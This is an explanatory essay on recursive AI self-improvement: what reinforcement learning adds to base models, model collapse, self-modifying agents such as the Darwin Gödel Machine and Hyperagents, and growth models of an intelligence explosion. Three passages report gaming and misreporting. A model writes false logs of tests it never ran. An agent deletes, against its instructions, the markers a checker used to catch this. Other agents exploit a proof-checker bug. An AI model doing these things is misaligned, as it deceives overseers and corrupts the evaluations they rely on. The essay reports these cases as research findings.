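Suppose a base model (a model before reinforcement learning) solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate per attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But if both models get 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the trained model will solve only the first.

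*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning.

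The likely reason is that the model learns from its own attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, the reward is always zero and training has nothing to reinforce, so the model learns least from the problems it is worst at. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this explanation and argues that a model can get past the limit if its training adds outside structure, such as a suitable sequence of problems.

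*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can already produce new abilities by making a model better at small steps that it then combines. This is plausible because improvements on each step compound. If a solution takes twenty steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time. The base model could in principle have produced that solution, but too rarely for anyone to find it by sampling.

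Experiments on combining skills support the same conclusion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle puzzles with more numbers than it had practised on, and expressions with structures it had not seen, although some lopsided structures remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems joined in pairs and tested them on problems joined in threes. A model with 4 billion weights got 69% right, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion got 78%, compared with 58%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so some of the gain could come from greater reliability.

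Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer to this dispute depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, training makes it succeed more often. If it can do every step but can't put them together, it needs practice at combining them. If it can't do the steps, it has to learn them some other way first. This seems the best reading of the conflicting results, though Qu's experiments used only three small models and artificial tasks.

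Even if the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, that limit need not match what people can do. A base model might produce, once in a thousand attempts, a proof that no mathematician has found, and reinforcement learning could then make such proofs common. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026 that appear to go beyond what mathematicians had managed. One is a proof from OpenAI that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in finite time. Another is a proof, which the proof-checking program Lean can verify, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be. They also mention hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean versions.

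Some of these may be wrong, particularly where Lean has not checked them, and Genewein and colleagues call the AI-written refutations of another well-known hypothesis only "candidate" ones. The results also don't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and long searches each contributed. But one correct proof of a problem that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve would be enough to show that AI isn't limited to human level in a field where a program can check the work.

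### When models learn from their own output

Estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI companies will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. The companies would like to make up the shortage with text written by models, which can produce unlimited amounts of it. But repeatedly training a model on its own unfiltered output can make each generation worse than the last, a problem known as model collapse.

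One cause is sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one in 1,000 human documents, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, the successor can't learn it, and neither can later models that learn only from the successor. Rare knowledge therefore disappears first. A low temperature would make this worse, because the model would choose common answers more often. It helped the chess models by removing unusual mistakes, but in training data it would also remove unusual moves that were right.

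AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games, 29 million in its longer training run, and became stronger than any earlier version of AlphaGo. Unlike a model copying its own text, it had a search that found better moves than the network would have chosen, and the rules of Go determined the winner regardless of the network's estimates. Its designers also kept the games varied by adding random noise to the search and choosing the first 30 moves of each game partly by chance. A new network replaced the current best only if it beat it in more than 55% of 400 test games.

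The same conditions can make a language model's output useful for training. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem once in 50 attempts and a program can identify the correct attempt. The developers train the next model on only that solution. The next model may solve the problem one time in five, and may start to solve others that the first model could not. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of data-driven improvement "memetic", and they cite several successful attempts to use model output after selecting or improving it. Keeping the original human text in the training data should also help, because a later model can then learn facts that an earlier model's output left out.

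Whether an AI can surpass people by learning from its own results depends on how reliably those results are checked. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others soon did the same. If developers had trained the next model on those "proofs", it would have learned to exploit the bug.

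### Exceeding people and improving oneself

AlphaGo Zero is far better at Go than any person, and it improved through a loop in which each network produced the games that trained a better one. This is recursive self-improvement in the inclusive sense. But people designed the network's architecture, the search and the training procedure, and none of these changed during a run. Skill at Go isn't self-amplifying in Chalmers's sense, since a stronger player is no better at designing Go programs. AlphaGo Zero might have played better Go after another year of training, but it would not have learned to do anything else.

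An AI can also help improve AI without being better than people at anything, as the copied researchers would. It can produce better training data or change the code and training methods.

Some AI research resembles Go in that a program can score the results. It can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster, and within hours or days whether a small model trained with that code has a lower loss. Models can learn from these results, so they may surpass the best engineers at such tasks fairly soon. Choosing which line of research should get a year of a laboratory's computing power is harder to learn, because the results arrive late, there are few past examples, and nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have achieved. Models might still become better than people at making this choice, but AlphaGo Zero's success is only weak evidence that they will.

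## How can an AI system improve itself, and what have experiments shown?

AlphaGo Zero adjusted its weights but could not change its own design. A program that can rewrite its design needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, since a bad change could damage the code needed to undo it. In theory, the program could prove that a change is good before making it, but working systems test their changes instead.

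### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, a design for a program with two parts. One part does the machine's job, such as controlling a robot, while the other searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its surroundings, along with a utility function, which scores its performance over its lifetime. The second part searches for a proof that rewriting a particular piece of code now would give a higher expected score than leaving it alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the change.

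The machine compares making a change now with searching further, so it does not adopt a small improvement that would rule out a much larger one later. The proof searcher is also part of the code, so the machine can replace it if it can prove that this would help. As long as the machine's axioms are true, each rewrite is the best choice open to it.

Nobody has made the design practical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the underlying model's training, so a tool that helps in one set-up may confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, a Gödel machine would need axioms that predict what a network with billions of weights will write once it has the tool, and no such axioms exist.

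Also, no program can, even in principle, decide for every possible change to every possible program whether the change is an improvement. Some changes are still easy to prove correct, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same output. But a machine restricted to such changes would not make most of the improvements engineers make to AI systems.

### Testing instead of proving

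An AI system can instead propose a change to itself, run the changed version on some tasks, keep the change if that version scores well, and repeat. This doesn't require a theory of why a change works. But a good score doesn't guarantee a real improvement, because the test covers only some tasks and the score depends partly on luck.

Luck matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose 80 agents each solve half of all tasks on average. On a test of 50 tasks, their scores will have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, and the best of the 80 will typically score about 67%. A loop that kept that agent would appear to have gained 17 points, even though the agent is no better than the others. Larger tests reduce the problem, and so does testing the winner again on new tasks.

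Someone also has to choose the score. In the experiments described here, people did.

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer, an early self-improving system that used a language model. A short program, called the improver, prompted the model to write better versions of other programs. The improver also worked on its own code, and its score was how well the programs it produced did at their tasks. This made it a small example of a system designed to get better at improving programs, although it changed only the program around the language model and left the model's weights the same.

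### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, applies the method to a coding agent's scaffold. The first agent had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then went as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, a store of every working agent so far.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
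3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries more, and the strongest agents get the longest tests.
5. If the new agent works, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The program chooses parents at random, with a weight for each agent of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

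where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that solves half its tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth has a weight of only 0.047. But once the better agent has ten working children, its own weight has fallen to 0.045, and the weaker one is slightly more likely to get the next turn. This keeps the search from spending all its time on one promising line. In the main run, agents twice scored below their parents and still led to the best agent in the end.

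The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and another 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive: only the latest working agent is modified | 23% | 14% |
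| Fixed improver: the starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy: the best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view part of a file and replace a few lines, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes many tasks not used in the search, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a large gain, though smaller than on the subset.

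The most useful comparison is with the fixed improver, which never got better at making changes but still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, against 30 for the full system. At most, the other 11 points came from agents becoming better at modifying themselves, which is the recursive part. Even 11 may be too high, because a full run cost about $22,000 in model use, compared with about $10,000 for each of the first two reduced versions. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger agents tended to cost more to run, so part of their advantage may come from doing more work on each task. The fixed improver's gains tapered off early, and it is unknown whether the full system would also have stalled in a longer run.

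The improvements did not always carry over to other models. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench with a different model raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the Polyglot scaffold, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the test tasks, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. The researchers take both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the second suggests that much of that scaffold made up for weaknesses in one model. The researchers acknowledge that better models may also need less help from a scaffold.

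### How the system gamed its score

In a separate experiment, the researchers had the system work on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a long exchange, the model sometimes wrote a false record of a passing test that it had not run. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log, and the agent lost points.

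Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 through changes that included better logging and removing false records from the model's output. Another agent got a perfect 2 after only two changes. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers the checker used to detect false records, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so it could still produce false records without the checker finding them.

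The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. When the researchers did not hide it, the agents cheated in this way more often. The cheating agent's score was no different from that of an agent that had solved the problem, so a loop with no other check would have kept the cheating agent as its best result.

In the main experiments, the model that proposed improvements could also read the benchmark's private tests for the task the parent had failed, so an agent could have built the answers into its code. The researchers found no sign of this in the logs or code changes. Performance improved on tasks that were not used in the search, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the whole result.

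### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself only because its task and its self-modification both involve programming. A system that evolved to write poetry would not get better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not alter the procedure that proposed each change, which people had written.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that restriction. Their successor system combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes in one program, which can edit both. It did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine at coding. It also learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, and was right about 71% of new papers, compared with 63% for an existing system that people had designed. In a third task, it wrote reward functions to train a simulated robot, and these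 did slightly better than a standard reward. The original Darwin Gödel Machine mostly failed at these last two tasks unless people adapted it to them.

Some of the changes helped the system improve itself in general. It wrote code to track its scores over time and kept notes on what had worked. After one change led it to accept 94% of papers, it recorded that it had over-corrected and wrote stricter grounds for rejection into the next version.

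To test whether the system had become better at making improvements, the researchers took the change-proposing part from earlier runs and gave it a new task, producing a good grader for answers to olympiad mathematics problems. They held that part fixed and allowed it 50 attempts. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, while those from the unevolved version scored zero. Transferring only the evolved change-proposing part produced a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the task-solving part. The zeros exaggerate the contrast, because the starting agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format, not because the model knew nothing about mathematics. Still, the unevolved version usually couldn't fix the format in 50 attempts.

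This is the clearest experimental evidence that a system has become better at improving, but it does not show that such gains compound. In longer runs of 200 rounds, where the improver could keep changing, systems with earlier practice reached 64% and systems without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier practice gave a head start, but most of that advantage had gone by the end. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

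Other successors change how the loop selects agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants are likely to perform, which may differ from how well the agent itself performs. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from 2026, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. This could keep the tests useful as agents improve, but it also gives the system some influence over what counts as an improvement.

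### Algorithms and chips

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies a similar loop to algorithms. A language model edits a program, another program runs and scores the result, and the model edits the better versions again. People choose the problem and supply the scoring program. AlphaEvolve has produced a faster method for multiplying matrices, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Google has also used it on data-centre scheduling and chip design.

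Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, made an important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total fell by much less because the operation is only a small part of training. An operation that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, which saves 1% of the total only if the operation used to take about 5% of it. Even making the operation instantaneous would have cut training time by only about 5%.

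A 1% saving on a large training run is worth a lot of money, and the improvement can be reused at no cost. But it is a small step in recursive self-improvement. Google could use it to train the next model about 1% longer, which would hardly make that model better at finding algorithms. Further savings would have to come from other operations, each of which also accounts for a limited share of the total.

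### The training recipe

Unlike the systems described so far, the agents in several experiments from 2026 trained better language models by changing the training recipe, which includes the data, the settings and the training code.

Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses the least computing power of these. An agent edits the training script for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and checks a single measure of quality. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or nearly 100 overnight. Karpathy set the time limit and the measure, and the agent mostly adjusts the network's dimensions and the training settings. Because experiments are so short, the agent can repeat one to see whether a gain was luck. But a five-minute test favours changes that help early in training, which may not be the best ones for a run that lasts weeks.

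*EvoMaster* (2026) describes a larger-scale experiment in which an agent had to train Google's Gemma model with 4 billion weights to do better on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The agent's first model scored zero on a small trial. The agent worked out that the model was failing because of how it answered, and fixed this by changing the format of the training examples and choosing a different version of the trained model to keep. After 50 steps, its final model got 30.13% right, with a standard error of 2.17 points. This was only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four possible answers.

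In the most ambitious experiment, *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon had agents train a 30-billion-weight version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each round, eight identical coding agents started from the same training code, which people had written and checked. One repeated the original recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change. A separate meta agent then used the results to rewrite the search instructions for the next round, following rules it could not edit.

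The researchers first tried dividing the work among specialist agents for data, training and testing, as a human team might. This failed because the agents built on each other's unfinished work, and small unnoticed differences accumulated until nobody could tell which changes had helped. In the version that worked, every round started from the original code, and only the instructions and a record of earlier findings carried over.

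The agents had an internal test, and they could also submit models to the competition's leaderboard:

| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system's final score of 0.86 ranked eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries at the start of June 2026. The best human entry scored 0.87. The system's gains on the leaderboard shrank from two points a round to one, possibly because the easy improvements had run out or because no one could score much above 0.87 on these puzzles.

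In the third round, the agents greatly improved the model's internal score on equation puzzles, a type it was weak on, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The meta agent then stopped asking for a higher internal score and looked for changes that might lower it while raising the leaderboard score. This worked in the fourth round. Shi and colleagues consider this the most important result, because the system detected that its measure was misleading and changed what it counted as evidence.

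This is useful behavior for an automated researcher, and the opposite of what the cheating agent did. But people had already instructed the meta agent, in its fixed rules, to prioritize the leaderboard and watch for gaps between the two scores. Without this outside score to correct the agents, the third round would have looked like the best. The leaderboard also guided the search, so the final score is not a completely independent test, and the researchers have run the experiment only once.

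The same system has trained Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. There are no human entries at those sizes for comparison, and the researchers claim only that the process runs.

### Would compounding require a system that can model itself?

All of these systems depend on outside tests. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from those behind the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor), argues that this dependence reflects a deeper obstacle. They propose that a system can keep improving without people only if it can simulate itself well enough to work out what to change. They call this point the introspection threshold.

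The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Ordinary machines make things simpler than themselves, but living things do not. His answer was a machine that follows a blueprint to build a new machine, then copies the blueprint without interpreting it and attaches the copy, so that the new machine can do the same. Von Neumann thought that below a certain complexity each generation would be worse than the last, but above it each could be as good or better.

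A program can refer to itself in a similar way. A quine is a program that prints its own code. It stores a template with a gap, and instructions for filling the gap with the template. It can't store a complete copy of its code, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene extends this from printing to any other operation. Kleene proved that for any procedure *f* that always finishes and turns one program into another, some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), as though it had access to its own code. Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified program. Kleene's theorem implies that some program does this to itself. If the modified program does the same, the process can continue. The limit on steps is necessary because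 a program simulating itself completely might never finish.

They also prove a converse, that a self-contained program able to change every part of itself in a directed way must contain a description of itself and a means of reading it. Current AI systems don't meet this condition. An agent can read its scaffold, but it usually can't access its model's weights, which would be far too large to fit in its working text anyway. Models' reports about themselves are also unreliable. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour, but other researchers have found no such advantage.

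The theorems are about what a program can change, not whether the changes are good. The threshold is a conjecture, and the team says that even a system above it might not improve. They cite evidence that language models often get worse when they revise their answers without outside feedback, which supports part of the conjecture. But this could also happen because the models judge their own work badly, and better tests would help with that whether or not the models could simulate themselves.

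Von Neumann's machine also gives a reason to doubt that introspection is necessary. Most random errors in its blueprint would do harm, but a few would be useful, and machines with those errors would leave more descendants. Over many generations, the machines could become more complex without any of them simulating itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine works in much the same way, except that a language model proposes the changes.

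The conjecture also concerns a stricter case than the one AI companies describe. A model that helps build its successor needs to predict how a change in training will affect the successor. It can test the change by training a small model and measuring the result, as human researchers do without a complete description of their own brains. The argument is therefore a reason to expect difficulty for an isolated system that rewrites itself, but it is much weaker when applied to a laboratory full of AI researchers with chips, data and tests.

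### How far the experiments answer the sceptics

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he points out that computer systems have improved themselves for decades through evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. He thinks the hard part is doing the research for a more powerful successor without relying on human expertise and physical infrastructure. He says this would mean having to "enhance your own training, enhance your hardware, and test it exhaustively" in the real world.

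Bentley is right that the basic method is old, but it can now alter a wider range of things. An older search for training settings could try only the values that people had listed, while the agents in the Amazon experiment rewrote the program that prepared the training data. A language model can also read the record of a failure and propose a relevant change, which is more likely to succeed than a random one. These are advances, though people still wrote the starting code and chose the tests.

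The experiments partly address Bentley's point about training. Agents can now improve the training recipe for a model with 30 billion weights and come close to the best human entry in a competition. But the model they trained did not do the next round of research, so the agents were not enhancing their own training in Bentley's sense. AlphaEvolve's work on chip design is a first step towards improving hardware, but people still decide whether to manufacture the result. None of the experiments comes close to exhaustive testing in the real world. They used coding problems, puzzles and other tasks that a program can score, and even on these tasks one agent got a perfect score by disabling the check.

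His conditions are stricter than recursive self-improvement in the inclusive sense requires. Human researchers have greatly improved AI using chips they did not design and tests that were far from exhaustive, and AI systems could do the same. The conditions are more reasonable for *autonomous* recursive self-improvement, particularly if the process has to continue for a long time.

Even a loop that met all of them might not compound. A laboratory can speed up without its improvements compounding, just by adding chips and staff. Burtsev (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* to show that a loop can also begin to amplify its own gains before anyone notices a change in pace. A rising benchmark score therefore can't establish whether improvement is compounding. Researchers would have to follow the loop through several generations and compare how much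 each gain in research ability adds to the next with how quickly further gains become harder to find.

*Hyperagents* measured something close to the first of these quantities when it tested transferred improvers, but only for one transfer and with the same language model throughout. In a stronger test, each model would help train its successor, and every generation would get the same computing power and the same research problem. If later generations produced larger improvements than earlier ones, even as the problem became harder, that would be evidence of compounding.

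## When would improvement speed itself up, and what could stall it?

As AI gets better, more AI research gets done, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the first effect outweighs the second. Economists have studied this balance in other kinds of research for decades, and much of the mathematics people now apply to recursive self-improvement comes from their work.

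### One equation, three outcomes

Let A be some measure of how good AI is, and suppose that the rate at which A grows depends only on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the overall pace and r determines the shape of the curve. Doubling A doubles the rate of growth if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1. The table starts from A = 1 and uses k = 1 per year.

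| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after six months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| A after one year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| A after 1.8 years | 3.6 | 6 | 100 |
| Time for the first doubling | 9.9 months | 8.3 months | 7.0 months |
| Time for the second | 14.1 months | 8.3 months | 5.0 months |
| Time for the third | 19.9 months | 8.3 months | 3.5 months |

When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When r is 0.5, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into two years. The exact solution is then A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which reaches 400 after 1.9 years and 40,000 after 1.99. A grows without limit as t approaches two years, where the formula divides by zero and the curve has a vertical asymptote.

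The three curves differ very little at first. Someone who measured A after six months with a 10% error could easily confuse them, although one leads to an explosion and another to a slowdown.

### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises the rate of progress by only 41%. The exponent β, which is greater than zero, represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3 and the staff stays the same, A's percentage growth rate falls by 19% each time A doubles.

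With a fixed staff, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress gradually slows. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had grown exponentially too.

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose AI can do all of the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning the amount of research labour that each chip supplies. A company with C chips then has L = CA researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

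dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With a fixed number of chips, r is therefore 1 + λ − β, and progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41% because it adds labour and lowers it by 19% because new ideas become harder to find, for a net increase of 15%. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, even though AI does all the research.

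### The case for an explosion in software alone

Chips and power stations take years to build, so an intelligence explosion that needed no new ones could arrive much sooner. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that this could happen. They suppose AI systems have fully automated AI research, and ask whether better algorithms would then supply enough AI labour to find the next improvements without more chips.

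The answer depends on the ratio λ/β, which researchers can estimate without knowing λ or β. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The ratio then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, the ratio would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson also use the letter r for this ratio. It differs from the exponent, but both pass 1 at the same point.

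*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers have found 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. More of the central estimates are above 1 than below it, but most of the ranges include 1. An estimate that counts only staff as research effort may also be too high if the laboratories' chips multiplied over the same period, because some of the discoveries would have been impossible without the extra chips.

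A ratio only slightly above 1 would accelerate progress only modestly. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 7%. After ten doublings, AI would be about a thousand times as efficient but improving only twice as fast as at the start. If the best possible software were about a thousand times as efficient as today's, improvement would stop there. In this example, a tenfold jump in the speed of progress when AI first takes over the research would matter more than the later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden therefore also model the size of that initial jump and how far software is from its limits.

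Eth and Davidson consider two further obstacles: training a new model takes months, and experiments use a lot of computing power. They reply that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past and could do so again. For example, if a training run takes four months and efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model in two months, or spend the full four months on a better one. It could also use part of each gain to shorten the next run, but each new model would then be a smaller improvement, and training would still take some time however efficient it became.

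### Growth without an asymptote

In August 2026, Ord made two corrections to this kind of model. The first is that growth can outrun every exponential without having an asymptote. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, any r above 1 gives an asymptote at some finite time, but the rate of growth might depend on A in another way. For instance,

dA/dt = A log A

If A grows at a rate of A log A, starting from A = 2 and with time in years, it reaches about 170 after two years and 1.1 million after three. It eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite at every date. To test whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time, Ord adds up the time A takes to climb each small step on the way there. The total is two years when the rate is A^1.5 and infinite when it is A log A.

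Ord gives a reason why a real process might behave like this. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as A grows, because there are more colleagues to learn from. If each one's contribution is proportional to log A, the total is proportional to A log A. He admits that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily change this relationship.

Ord's second correction matters more. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. A company designs, trains and tests a model before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it stays at six months, only four generations fit into two years, and each adds a finite amount, so A can become enormous but not infinite. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum.

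An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to approach zero quickly, as in Yudkowsky's example of emulations that design faster and faster chips. If the first generation takes six months and each one after that takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into twelve months. If each adds one unit to A, A passes every finite level before the year ends. But if the generation times shrink more slowly, to 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months and so on, with the *n*th taking 6/*n* months, the total time grows without limit and no asymptote occurs.

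The halving series quickly becomes absurd as a description of AI development, because the tenth generation would take about eight and a half hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds. Suppose instead that every generation takes at least a month. The first three generations still finish after ten and a half months, and then one finishes each month. This minimum removes the asymptote, but growth is still very fast. If capability doubles in every generation, it is 16 times its starting level after eleven and a half months and about 65,000 times after twenty-three and a half. With a constant six-month generation, it would take two years to reach 16 times.

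Ord expects each kind of improvement to have its own minimum cycle time. Cycles now range from seconds for scaffolds to decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines. The fast cycles change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. If each cycle improves AI by a fixed percentage, he thinks growth might first accelerate as machines take over the slow human steps, then settle into exponential growth at a faster rate, and finally level off near some limit.

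Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about cycle time with a different model. He compares how much an improvement in AI's research ability contributes to later improvements with how quickly research gets harder. If the ratio is 1.5, gains amplify themselves, but with a six-month cycle they can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many chips and researchers a company adds. The amplification could also end as research gets harder. In his reference case, the difficulty doubles by the time AI is halfway to the limit of the current approach. If AI's contribution to research stayed the same, a ratio that started at 1.5 would fall to 0.75 by then, and gains would no longer amplify themselves.

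### A threshold that researchers can measure

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test for self-sustaining acceleration that doesn't require full automation. It uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. They multiply three of them:

1. how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises, after allowing for harder ideas
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
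3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency rises

Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1, because each round of the loop produces a larger improvement than the last. If the product is below 1, each round adds less.

For the first elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which gives an elasticity of 1. For the third, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Models trained with three times as much computing power score about seven points higher (6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of computing power), and they assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect.

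They have almost no direct evidence for the second elasticity, so they work out how large it would have to be. The condition is

1 × (research effort gained per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

which requires a gain of about 15% per point. At that level, tripling efficiency would add seven ECI points, seven points would triple research effort, and triple the effort would triple efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

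Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has actually contributed about 9% per point. They base this on the 16-point rise in the score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at the start of this period, and for the end they use the fourfold gain that Anthropic engineers themselves reported. At 9% per point, tripling efficiency would increase research effort 1.9-fold, which would raise efficiency another 1.9-fold, then 1.4-fold, and so on.

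Both numbers are uncertain, so the gap between 9% and 15% is only weak reassurance. The 9% is probably too high as an average, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and a gain on engineering tasks is larger than a gain in research as a whole. A twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. However, the average may hide a recent increase. If AI had made the engineers 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all sixteen, the average gain per point would be 9% over all sixteen but about 15%, the threshold, over the last eight.

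The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency go up to tenfold. If efficiency grew that fast and research effort only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the existing 9% is already enough. The threshold would rise if research effort is growing faster than the researchers assume, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If total effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency triples, the threshold is about 22%. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than as evidence that acceleration is far off.

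Ord also warns that the elasticities can change as AI improves, so a product above 1 over some period doesn't prove that an explosion is under way, and a product below 1 doesn't rule one out. He regards such measurements as real but limited evidence, and suggests that companies should also report their generation times.

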